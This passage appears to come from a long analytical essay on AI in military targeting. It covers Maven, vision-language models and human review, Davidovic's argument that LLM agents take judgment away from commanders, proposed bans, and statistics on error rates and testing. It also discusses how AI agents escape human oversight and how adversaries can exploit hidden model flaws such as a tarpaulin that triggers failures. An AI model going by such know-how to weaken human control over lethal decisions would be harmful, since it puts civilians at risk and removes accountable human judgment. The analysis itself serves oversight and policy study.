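The American strike in Iraq in 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi raises a similar problem. In February that year Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find targets for a wave of air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Her statement doesn't show whether the software picked out the place where al-Rawi died or whether someone had already chosen it from other intelligence.

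As with Minab, no published official finding seems to establish that AI contributed to his death. An army that doesn't record which targets came from software and which from people may be unable to determine whether AI contributed to a death, even if it wants to.

Looking at many strikes together avoids some of this difficulty. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm increased when the military introduced the system, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes or their locations might have changed at the same time. But the findings still count against claims that AI has already made targeting more precise, because civilian deaths didn't fall as those claims would lead us to expect.

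Shoker and Dorsey cite an Airwars count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the campaign. Nobody can say how many people the same campaign would have killed without AI, or whether a campaign of that size would have happened at all.

### The 97 per cent claim

The Pentagon says AI can also help reviewers protect civilians. Its annual report to Congress on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Shoker and Dorsey discuss, describes a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. The two tools reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent during an Army exercise.

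A 97 per cent cut in time turns an hour's work into less than two minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the claim. They also rightly point out that saving time isn't the same as improving accuracy, since a reviewer could save even more time by approving everything without reading it. To show that the tools protect civilians, the Pentagon would need to report how many schools, clinics and homes the reviewers missed with and without them.

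Still, speed may be valuable here. An army might run a two-minute check 1,000 times a day, which it won't do if each check takes an hour. Civilians should benefit if the army spends the time it saves looking harder at doubtful buildings. But if it uses that time to approve more targets, each building gets no more attention than before, and any mistakes in the software's data will affect more targets.

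The staffing figures aren't encouraging. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the same Pentagon report shows that the centre shrank from roughly 40 people in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year. Working 33 times faster might reduce the need for staff, but only on the one task in the exercise, and someone still has to find out when the tools are wrong.

Shoker and Dorsey add a legal argument that works against the Pentagon. Attackers must take feasible precautions, so an army whose software makes more precautions feasible may be legally required to take more of them. For example, an army that can check a building against recent records in two minutes has a weaker excuse for skipping the check.

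### What independent judgment would require

A person can press "approve" without judging anything, so an army that claims its people judge for themselves needs some way to show that they do.

Reviewers need the raw imagery, with its date, and they should record their own view before they see the model's description. This would take up some of the time the software is meant to save, but an army could do it for a random sample of targets and learn how often reviewers change their minds after reading the description.

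Reviewers need more than imagery to judge a target for themselves. The Kabul analysts had hours of it and still saw what an earlier report had led them to expect. At Minab, the important fact was a building's change of use, which a reviewer might not have been able to see from above. At least one reviewer should therefore start without the original intelligence report, and someone should check the target against records that the nominating system didn't use.

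The time allowed for each target should depend on the checks it needs. A radar station in open country may take a minute, while a building beside a town may take hours. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects before time runs out, a tired or overloaded reviewer who doesn't respond in effect approves it. Requiring approval before each strike means that overload delays the attack instead, which fits better with the legal presumption that people are civilians in cases of doubt.

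The rate at which reviewers reject targets is the most obvious evidence that they judge for themselves, but it can mislead. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. One reviewer rejects 50 at random and catches two or three of the mistakes. Another checks carefully, also rejects 50, and catches 40, yet both have a rejection rate of 5 per cent. A very low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its nominations.

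An army could tell the two reviewers apart by planting known mistakes in exercises, such as schools still listed as the barracks they used to be, or descriptions that call a camera a rifle. It would then count how many the reviewers catch. The mistakes would have to be fairly rare, as they would be with good software, because the Australian cadets stopped trusting labels that were wrong half the time.

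The army should also count how often reviewers follow the model when it is right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake but be useless. Someone who follows the model 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong is barely judging. If they followed it only 10 per cent of the time when it was wrong, they would be adding a great deal. An army could publish both percentages without revealing any targets.

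## Does contextual machine reasoning defeat the proposals that divide the work?

Protecting reviewers' independence makes sense only if contextual judgment should stay with people. Many division-of-labour proposals reserve it for people on the grounds that machines can't handle context. VLMs can handle some context, so that reason may be disappearing.

### The argument from capability

The challenge to the proposals has three steps:

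1. People should keep contextual judgment because machines can't do it, or do it much worse.
2. VLMs can now do some of it.
3. The case for keeping that part of the work with people is therefore weaker than it was.

*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) gives a hopeful version of step 2. Vincent Boulanin directs research on AI governance at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He suggests that models trained on images and text could let robots go beyond detecting separate objects and understand how objects and people relate. If people are running towards something, such a model could suggest why. A weapon might use this ability to recognise soldiers who are hors de combat, or to help estimate harm to civilians. It might also talk to enemy soldiers who seem to be surrendering.

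Boulanin presents these as possibilities, and most of them are still unproven. A VLM can suggest four reasons why people are running, which an object detector can't do, but an officer needs to know which reason is right. Public tests give decent evidence that VLMs can name vehicles, but almost none that they can recognise a surrender.

On the other hand, models should be compared with how real people perform. People misread the Kabul footage, and trainee officers shot at cameras, so even a fairly poor model could do better at some tasks. The strength of the argument from capability therefore depends on the task. It has some force for telling a working tank from a wreck, but very little yet for deciding whether a man has surrendered.

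The argument from contextual machine reasoning also works only against proposals that depend on what machines can't do. The War on the Rocks article is vulnerable to it because the article keeps judgment with people on the grounds that machine intelligence is brittle. Goldfarb and Lindsay are less vulnerable, since their scheme already has machines interpret data and people choose goals and values. The ICRC's case is only partly vulnerable, because its claim that legal duties fall on people doesn't depend on what machines can do.

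Contextual machine reasoning doesn't affect arguments from dignity either. According to these arguments, killing someone without any person having considered his life fails to treat him as a human being, even if the weapon never hits the wrong person.

These proposals still depend on the human exercising real judgment. A commander who approves whatever the machine reports is legally responsible for a judgment he or she never made, and one who approves a target in two seconds has hardly considered that person's life. So the proposals that survive the argument from capability face a different challenge, which doesn't depend on how capable the machines are.

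### Davidovic's argument

Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, makes this second challenge in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). She writes about agents built on large language models. Such an agent plans a series of steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, looks at the results and repeats the process until it meets its goal.

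Her main example is data fusion, which combines feeds from many sensors and reports into one picture of the battlefield. A commander might type that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and ask which one. The agent could search all the available feeds and find that three cameras had picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes. Older software could search only for things its programmers had anticipated.

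Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents useful, and argues that the same features take decisions away from people.

| Feature | Example | What the agent now decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | The agent recalls that shade from trees changed a vehicle's colour last time, so it sends another sensor or accepts a lower confidence level | When the evidence is good enough, and when to ask a human |
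| Interpretation | A drone shows four vehicles, but other reports suggest a different number, and the agent treats the mismatch as significant | What conflicting evidence means |
| Goal-directedness | Told to keep control of the air over a sector, the agent sets its own sub-goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears | What the commander's order requires |
| Dynamic memory | New radar data resemble a pattern that came before an earlier ambush, so the agent raises its threat assessment | Which past events matter now |

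In her terms, two kinds of authority move to the machine. Epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form the beliefs that a decision rests on. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally or legally, including choices that assign responsibility. Programmers can write a rule for when the agent must consult a human, but if the language model interprets that rule, the model still decides when it applies.

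People want human judgment in targeting for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, dignity and institutional stability. Davidovic proposes a minimum requirement that should suit all of them: human judgment must be part of the explanation of why the outcome happened. She means an explanation in the ordinary sense, the things we would mention first if someone asked why this target was hit and not another.

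When an agent has done the data fusion, she argues, an account of the strike would start with what the agent selected and how it interpreted it, and would barely mention the person who approved the strike. She concludes that armies can't use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal settings and still meet the requirement of human judgment.

The Kabul strike fits her account of explanation quite well, although the analysts were people, not machines. Anyone explaining why the missile hit Ahmadi's car would start with the report about a Corolla and the analysts' interpretation of his errands, and would mention the final approval much later.

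### Three objections to Davidovic

One objection is that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they develop and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that a human needn't decide every step, but thinks human judgment can become too remote from the result to serve its purpose. An agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans as its memory grows may do things that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain.

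Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, because real oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on human judgment. But she can't see how a person could follow so many decisions in real time. Another AI system would have to do the monitoring, and it would be interpreting too. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents.

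The most obvious objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with a story in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor makes the final decision to charge an innocent man, but she does so mainly because of what the officer left out.

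The story is persuasive for cases where the prosecutor could not have learned about the video. If she could have asked for it but didn't, her failure is also a large part of the explanation. The same is true of a commander who could have opened the drone footage but didn't. Davidovic's conclusion therefore depends on how much of the underlying evidence the final decision-maker can access, which may be very little in a busy data-fusion system.

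Her standard also shifts slightly. In one place human judgment must be a "key part" of the explanation, and in another it need only be a part. A commander who tells the agent what to look for and rejects some of its suggestions would probably meet the weaker version. Many commanders in armies without any AI would fail the stronger one, because their staff choose what the commanders see, as the officer did for the prosecutor.

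Davidovic could reply that when human staff select the evidence, the judgment is still human, even if it isn't the commander's. That seems right, and it means her argument is about the whole chain of people and machines. An army could then meet her standard by keeping people in the middle of the chain to interpret the evidence, instead of adding another approval at the end.

### Does the argument cover a model that only describes images?

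A VLM that receives one image and returns one description clearly has only one of Davidovic's four features, interpretation. It has little initiative, because it can't send a drone for a second look or decide when to consult an officer. It has no memory of earlier images unless the software provides it, and its goals come from the prompt.

That feature matters because the choice between "wounded" and "hiding" can decide how an officer sees a man. But an officer who has the image can disagree with the description, and the officer's judgment then helps explain what happens next. Davidovic herself says that human judgment can reduce the safety risks of object recognition in attack drones. A VLM that only describes images is somewhere between object recognition and the agents she discusses.

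Where the division between machine perception and human judgment falls depends mostly on the software around the VLM. Suppose a VLM describes 10,000 drone images overnight, and the system forwards the 20 whose descriptions mention weapons. An officer studies those 20 carefully and approves a strike on a man beside a truck. One of the other 9,980 images, taken an hour earlier, shows the same man handing out food from the same truck. The officer never sees that image and has no reason to ask for it.

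That is the prosecutor's situation, and the VLM has created it without recommending anything. Davidovic's argument therefore applies to a VLM that only describes images when its descriptions determine which evidence people see. The argument is much weaker when someone has already chosen the image and looks at it together with the description. In the first case, giving the VLM memory and control of the sensors would make it the kind of agent she describes. Scout AI's Fury, which plans missions and redirects drones, is already close to that.

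### Prohibition or limits

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, M.L. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, proposes a ban on using generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. The ban would include assistive tools, so it would also cover a VLM that helps a human choose targets.

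Part of the case is that generative AI can't reason under great uncertainty. Cummings's example is a factory in Iraq that the United States bombed in 1991. A sign in English said that the factory made baby milk, and the Americans said the sign was a ruse to hide a biological weapons plant. People still argue about who was right. Reading the sign was easy, but someone also had to judge whether the factory had ever made either product, whether it could have switched, and why the sign was in English.

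Some of the paper's evidence is out of date. The paper reports that GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12 per cent of attempts, and it treats mathematics as a weakness of generative AI, although models from late 2026 solve hard mathematics problems. But the proposed ban depends on hallucinations being unpredictable rather than on those results, and better average scores don't make hallucinations predictable.

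To lift the ban, Cummings requires only that people find out when hallucinations are likely, not that they eliminate them. If a self-driving car tends to detect nonexistent objects in dark tunnels, for example, engineers could give it brighter headlights. An army that knew a VLM reports nonexistent rifles when men wear camouflage could require a second kind of evidence in those cases.

Cummings acknowledges a difficulty with waiting. Developers of self-driving cars learned how often their cars brake for nonexistent objects only by putting them on real roads, and a military model's worst faults may never appear if it is used only in simulations. Cummings proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, along with physical test ranges where systems can be tested safely in realistic conditions. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026) also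 calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but recommends strict governance and testing for AI-enabled weapons in general rather than outright bans.

Boulanin thinks it would be reasonable to avoid the risk until there are proper methods for evaluating generative AI. He rejects this option because the United States, China and Russia would find it politically unacceptable, and would doubt each other's promises even if they agreed to a pause. He disagrees with Cummings much more about politics than about the technology. His objection also doesn't prevent a single army from deciding to wait.

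Boulanin sorts the dangers into accidents, misuse by opponents, and structural risks such as faster wars and weaker human control. He also applies SIPRI's three conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. People must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, operate it within the rules, and trace what it did back to someone responsible. All three are harder to satisfy with generative models, because the models are opaque and tests can't cover every situation in which they will be used.

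He recommends limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use. He also recommends giving each system a specific purpose and tests designed for that purpose, which the army should repeat after every significant update. Retesting matters because, in the Minab test by Vals AI, Claude Opus 5.5 named targets far more often than Opus 4.5, so approval of the older model would have meant very little for the newer one.

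Boulanin expected armies to begin with support work, such as maintenance and intelligence analysis, and to bring generative AI into weapons slowly. But much of the interpreting happens in intelligence analysis, so an army could keep every VLM out of its weapons and still use one to determine what a scene means before a commander looks at it.

### Moving judgment upstream

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants people to exercise judgment earlier. He imagines soldiers who have intelligence linking a threat to a white van, much like what happened in Kabul. A given white van may be harmless, so the soldiers look at how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area.

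Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for deciding to kill. He also argues that a situation too strange for a model trained on a great deal of operational data may be too strange for one tired person with a few seconds to decide.

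On this view, the most important human decisions come before deployment. Any system has to trade missed threats against attacks on harmless people, and commanders, lawyers and politicians should set that balance in advance. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of questioning each strike. People along the chain would be responsible for their own failures, including an engineer who ignored a known fault or a procurement officer who skipped the checks.

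Santoro is right that an operator shouldn't choose the acceptable risk to civilians on the spot. But setting that risk in advance doesn't determine whether a given van contains a bomb. A rule might permit firing only if the system reports at least 95 per cent confidence, and a VLM may report that much confidence when it misidentifies jugs as explosives.

His case against human overrides is strongest when the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. Neither was quite true in Kabul, where the surveillance lasted about eight hours and someone could have tried to find out who the driver was. A person who can make a phone call or wait for the van to leave a busy street adds something the model lacks. Upstream judgment looks most promising for narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles at sea, where designers can anticipate nearly everything that matters.

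Others would go further and delegate the decision itself. Cummings quotes Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that armies should let AI "function without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". A more careful proposal would delegate only the tasks that machines have been shown to do better than people. If a model mistook fewer ambulances for targets than trained analysts do, insisting on the analysts would lead to more deaths. For now, nobody can apply this test to most contextual judgments, because the necessary comparisons with people don't exist. Even clear evidence that a machine did better would address only the worry about safety, not the arguments from responsibility and dignity.

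### Too unreliable for weapons but good enough for advice?

The AI company Anthropic drew its own line between machine and human work by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which he published on 26 February, two days before the campaign against Iran began.

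Amodei writes that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. He adds that without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops show every day. His objection rests on what the models can do, and he treats it as temporary. He says fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, and Anthropic offered to help make them more reliable. He supports partly autonomous weapons and the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

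Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, replies that this position is inconsistent. If the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, she argues, they must also be too unreliable for decision support. She calls the distinction superficial because the main difference between the two is a human in the loop, who is likely to be subject to automation bias.

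Whether a human check invalidates her inference depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. In an invented example, a model nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and an army accepts errors in at most 2 per cent of its strikes. With a 10 per cent error rate, the model fails badly as an autonomous weapon. If a reviewer approves every correct target and catches 90 of the errors, about 1 per cent of the approved targets are wrong and the combined system passes. If the reviewer catches 20, about 8 per cent are wrong and it fails. The reviewer has to catch at least 82 for the system to pass.

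Khlaaf's conclusion doesn't follow from unreliability alone. A system can be too unreliable to act by itself and still be useful to someone who checks it well. Her inference is good when the checks are weak, and there is reason to expect that in wartime. Cummings thinks that operators who face a lot of false information under time pressure will become overloaded and start accepting the system's output.

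The check will also catch visible errors, such as a broom reported as a rifle, more often than omissions or mistakes about intent.

Khlaaf overstates part of her case when she says generative AI is often only about 50 per cent accurate. Accuracy varies greatly with the task, as the test results on altered pictures and on radar targets show. Her broader point is still a serious problem for Anthropic's position. Amodei's distinction holds only if reviewers catch most of the errors that matter, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon seems to have published figures showing that they do.

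### What the policy formulas require

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As Modern War Institute contributor Santoro notes, it doesn't specify where or how anyone should exercise that judgment, and doesn't require a human in the loop for every decision. A commander could probably satisfy it by approving a well-tested system that interprets scenes by itself.

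The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS ties the UN phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to compliance with the law. A government could read this to mean that human judgment is only a means of compliance. A machine that interprets scenes better might then reduce how much human judgment is appropriate, and the argument from capability would apply to the UN phrase itself. A government could also read compliance as requiring people to make the legal assessments. They would then need enough evidence to make them, and a sentence from a VLM won't be enough when they have to judge what a man intends.

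According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked states whether, under the phrase, people can sometimes exercise judgment and control indirectly, for example before a system selects its target. If states answered yes, the UN formula would be close to Santoro's position.

Other wording could restrict VLMs more directly. The ICRC (2026) notes that an August draft would have required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A VLM could easily meet the last requirement if a plausible paragraph were enough, but a faithful account of what produced its answer would be hard to provide.

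It is also unclear which systems the UN rules would cover. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, examines the description that the expert group adopted in September, which refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have excluded components such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, if the battery could fire without that data.

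Sari thinks the new wording could cover an analytical engine in a network of sensors merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. A VLM that describes drone footage could be such an engine. States might then have to review its legality as part of a weapon, even if the army bought it as an analyst's tool. But the chair said the change in wording made no real difference, and Sari isn't sure that states intended the wider reading. The system may fall outside the description anyway if a human operator has to approve every strike, however much of the interpreting the VLM does.

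### The UN decision of November 2026

States could have settled some of this at a UN conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Instead, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement starts work on rules but does not commit any state to making them binding.

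Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. Reuters reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, and that opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on an agreement to start in 2026. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, still called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

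The agreement gives governments two years to decide whether a person must interpret the scene or may rely on a machine's interpretation. They may well avoid the question, because the convention works by consensus among 128 states. Any one of them can block a clear answer, and vague wording has been the easiest to agree on. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to move the talks outside the convention.

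## How reliable would machine judgment have to be to carry moral weight?

If states allow commanders to rely on a machine's interpretation of a scene, they will also have to decide how good that interpretation must be. The answer depends on how much moral weight the interpretation carries, meaning how far it may count toward justifying a decision to use or withhold force.

### A prompt, a piece of evidence or the last word

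Suppose a VLM flags a man on a ridge as setting up a mortar. If an officer treats the alert as a prompt to look again, the model only has to be right often enough to be worth the officer's time. One correct alert in ten may be enough if a second look takes a few seconds and nobody assumes that a scene without an alert is safe.

The officer could also count the report as evidence, alongside an intercepted radio message. The army then needs to know how often the model makes this claim wrongly in similar conditions. The report also has to add information beyond the radio message, and it may not if that message was already in the model's prompt.

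The model's report could instead determine whether the army attacks, either because a weapon fires in response to it or because the officer approves whatever the model reports. Nobody is then left to catch a mistake, so the army makes whatever errors the model makes.

### Holding fire and shooting

It takes less evidence to justify holding fire than to justify shooting. This is partly because the law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt, and partly because the two mistakes are not equally bad. Let $p$ be the probability that a man is a fighter, $c$ the badness of killing a civilian and $m$ the badness of letting a fighter go. Shooting has an expected badness of $(1-p)c$ and holding fire has one of $pm$, so shooting is the lesser evil only if:

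$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go, the probability $p$ that the target is a fighter has to be above 0.9 to justify a strike. Suppose an officer is 95 per cent sure that a man is a fighter, and a VLM then reports that he may be raising his hands, which lowers the figure to 85 per cent. The officer should hold fire, even though the man is still probably a fighter. A VLM can therefore justify calling off a strike at a much lower level of reliability than it would need to justify starting one.

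The formula is crude, and $m$ can be large because a fighter who gets away may kill people. If he is about to set off a bomb in a crowd, the threshold is much lower. But an officer who holds fire can often change the decision a minute later, which is impossible after a killing.

An army could allow a VLM to block strikes but never to authorise them. Opponents would try to trigger the block with fake surrenders or misleading patterns. A less obvious danger is that officers would start to treat the absence of a block as approval.

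### The case from outcomes

Some writers think the only important question is which arrangement kills fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers in war, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, he calls the present level of innocent civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

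Arkin gives six reasons why robots might do better:

- They don't need to protect themselves, so they can wait when they are unsure of a target.
- They can carry better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- They feel no fear or anger.
- They need not force new information into an existing belief, a habit that may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- They can combine more information, faster.
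- They could watch the soldiers around them and report crimes.

These reasons don't all apply equally well to VLMs. The point about self-preservation is sound, but it applies to any weapon with nobody on board. The crew that struck Ahmadi's car was in Qatar and in no danger from him. The point about existing beliefs is weaker now, because VLMs also tend to follow a misleading briefing or report what a scene normally contains instead of what is there.

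A machine's lack of emotion may be a drawback as well as an advantage. According to the ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), emotions are indispensable for flexible moral reasoning and self-regulation. Arkin's own evidence partly supports this. He cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since disputed the figure, and Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to train soldiers to fight. But reluctance to kill also protects people, and a machine has no such reluctance unless someone designs a substitute.

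An obvious objection to judging policies by total deaths is that this can sacrifice some people for the benefit of others. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, try to answer this objection with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, reducing deaths to 20. Another reduces deaths to 11 but raises the risk for one million people fivefold, to 1 in 100,000. Those million people could reasonably object to the second policy, even though it saves more lives.

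Simpson and Müller set two conditions for autonomous weapons. The weapons must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as technologically feasible. If both hold, they think the civilians have no good complaint, even though most of the benefit goes to the soldiers who no longer have to fight.

This reasoning requires more of a VLM than good average performance. Suppose a model halves the number of civilians an army kills by mistake but doubles the risk for men who wear scarves. Those men are in the same position as Lenman's one million. An army would need to measure the model's errors separately for each group that the model might treat differently, and published tests on military video don't do this.

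In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) rejects the comparison with human soldiers altogether. He argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers typically kill three. He suggests that the right standard for deciding whether to attack an innocent person may be perfection.

His example works because the killing is deliberate or negligent. Soldiers who take care and still make a mistake are in a different position, and the law recognises this. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle from a trial after the Second World War. The disagreement is about whether using a model with a known error rate counts as taking care. Using such a model seems negligent if a feasible check would have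 caught the error, and much less so if every alternative was worse.

### Which humans should a model have to beat?

Arkin takes his human baseline from a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

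These figures are alarming, but they measure attitudes and misconduct, not how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter, which is the error a VLM would have to reduce. And the survey covers troops on the ground, many of them angry or grieving, whereas a VLM would mostly do the work of remote analysts watching screens.

A fair test would give people and the model the same cases and let the people do what they do in practice, such as wait, phone someone or ask for another camera. It would also compare the model with the people it would replace. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes that infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at an enemy before firing, while a pilot often can't tell who is wounded, so the law expects less of the pilot. If an army sends a drone to do the infantry's job, doing better than a pilot would be too low a standard.

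The comparison should also include people working with the model. Suppose a model alone gets 5 per cent of its decisions wrong, trained analysts 8 per cent, and the two together 3 per cent. The model is more accurate than the analysts, but nobody should let it work alone. Simpson and Müller's condition that risk be as low as feasible would also rule that out. The figures are invented, and earlier experiments show that adding a machine can make people perform worse.

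The number of strikes matters as well as the error rate, so someone who cares about outcomes should count the dead across the whole campaign. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) compares a hypothetical soldier who picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. If the machine makes strikes so cheap that the army carries out 5,000 instead of 1,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from 200 to 250.

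### Ninety-five per cent accuracy in a crowd

A model's accuracy also means little until we know what share of the people it assesses are fighters. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters, and a model correctly identifies 95 per cent of the fighters and 95 per cent of the civilians.

| | Model says "fighter" | Model says "civilian" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19 | 1 | 20 |
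| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The model flags 68 people, and 49 of them are civilians. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter is:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28$$

The flag raises the probability that a person is a fighter from 2 per cent to 28 per cent, which makes it a very useful prompt for further investigation and fairly good evidence. Relying on it alone would be disastrous, because an army that shot everyone the model flagged would kill more than two civilians for each fighter.

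For 95 per cent of the people it flags to be fighters, the model could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians, so it would have to be right about civilians 99.9 per cent of the time. On a front line where half of the 1,000 people are fighters, the original model would already meet the 95 per cent standard, since it would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians. The same software could therefore be acceptable in a trench system but indefensible in a market town, where a much smaller share of the people are fighters.

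Of the 68 people flagged, 49 are civilians. If they were checked with an independent second test of equal accuracy, it would on average still flag 18 fighters and two or three civilians, while a second copy of the same model might flag all 49 civilians again.

The table also shows that the model's labels are a better reason to hold fire than to shoot. Of the 932 people the model labels as civilians, 931 are civilians. That reliability comes mostly from the town's population being nearly all civilian, but an officer would still have excellent grounds for leaving those people alone.

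### Three thousand trials without a failure

An army might respond by demanding a very low error rate, such as 1 in 1,000. Proving that a model meets it takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need a number of trials that a model failing exactly that often would survive no more than 5 per cent of the time:

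$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The model needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. A standard of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The figure of 3,000 labelled images applies to each kind of judgment separately. If only 30 of the images show someone surrendering and the model gets all 30 right, the testers can only rule out a failure rate above roughly 10 per cent for surrenders. The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 frames from ten videos are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000.

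The trials must also resemble the situations in which the army will use the model, in roughly the same proportions. This is hard in war, even without deception, because conditions change. Civilians might flee in borrowed army trucks, for example, or people might start wearing heavy coats when winter comes.

Reliability is much harder to establish by testing when an opponent can adapt. Suppose a model fails only when a certain striped tarpaulin is in view, which happens in 1 ordinary scene in 10,000. The model would get through 3,000 test trials without a failure about three times in four, and its failure rate in ordinary scenes would be far below 1 in 1,000. If the enemy then discovers the flaw and hangs the tarpaulin on every truck, the failure rate could approach 100 per cent, even though the testers were honest and did the statistics correctly.

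Their result applied to scenes that nobody had chosen to fool the model. In war, an enemy who has seen how the model behaves will choose many of the scenes to make it fail. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't solve this. It is well worth having a red team look for such flaws before the enemy does. But if the team finds none, the model may be sound or the team may not have thought of tarpaulins, and no formula can convert the team's failure to find a flaw into an error rate for the model.

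### Ten errors in a year or ten in a morning

Even an accurate error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of misidentifying its target in each of 1,000 engagements, it will make ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, the total will almost always be between 3 and 20, scattered over the campaign, so investigators would have a chance to notice the early ones and prevent the rest.

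Now suppose the model is perfect except in a particular kind of dust haze. Over 100 days with ten engagements a day, the haze appears on one day, and the model gets all ten identifications wrong, perhaps in the same town. The error rate is still 1 per cent. In a more extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update makes every identification in the campaign wrong. The average is again ten errors, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

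A flaw in a VLM, like a hidden bias, would affect every unit that runs it. But engineers who find the flaw can correct it everywhere at once, which is impossible with human analysts.

An army that trusted a model to make the final decision would therefore need to limit how many engagements took place before someone checked the results. With a limit of five, the haze would cause at most five deaths or wrong strikes before a person checked. The limit has to be fairly low to help, and a low limit removes much of the speed that made the model attractive.

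### Can moral judgment be written down?

Even if a model passed all these tests, some philosophers would still object to letting it decide whether someone dies. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two such objections, both meant to hold however good the technology becomes.

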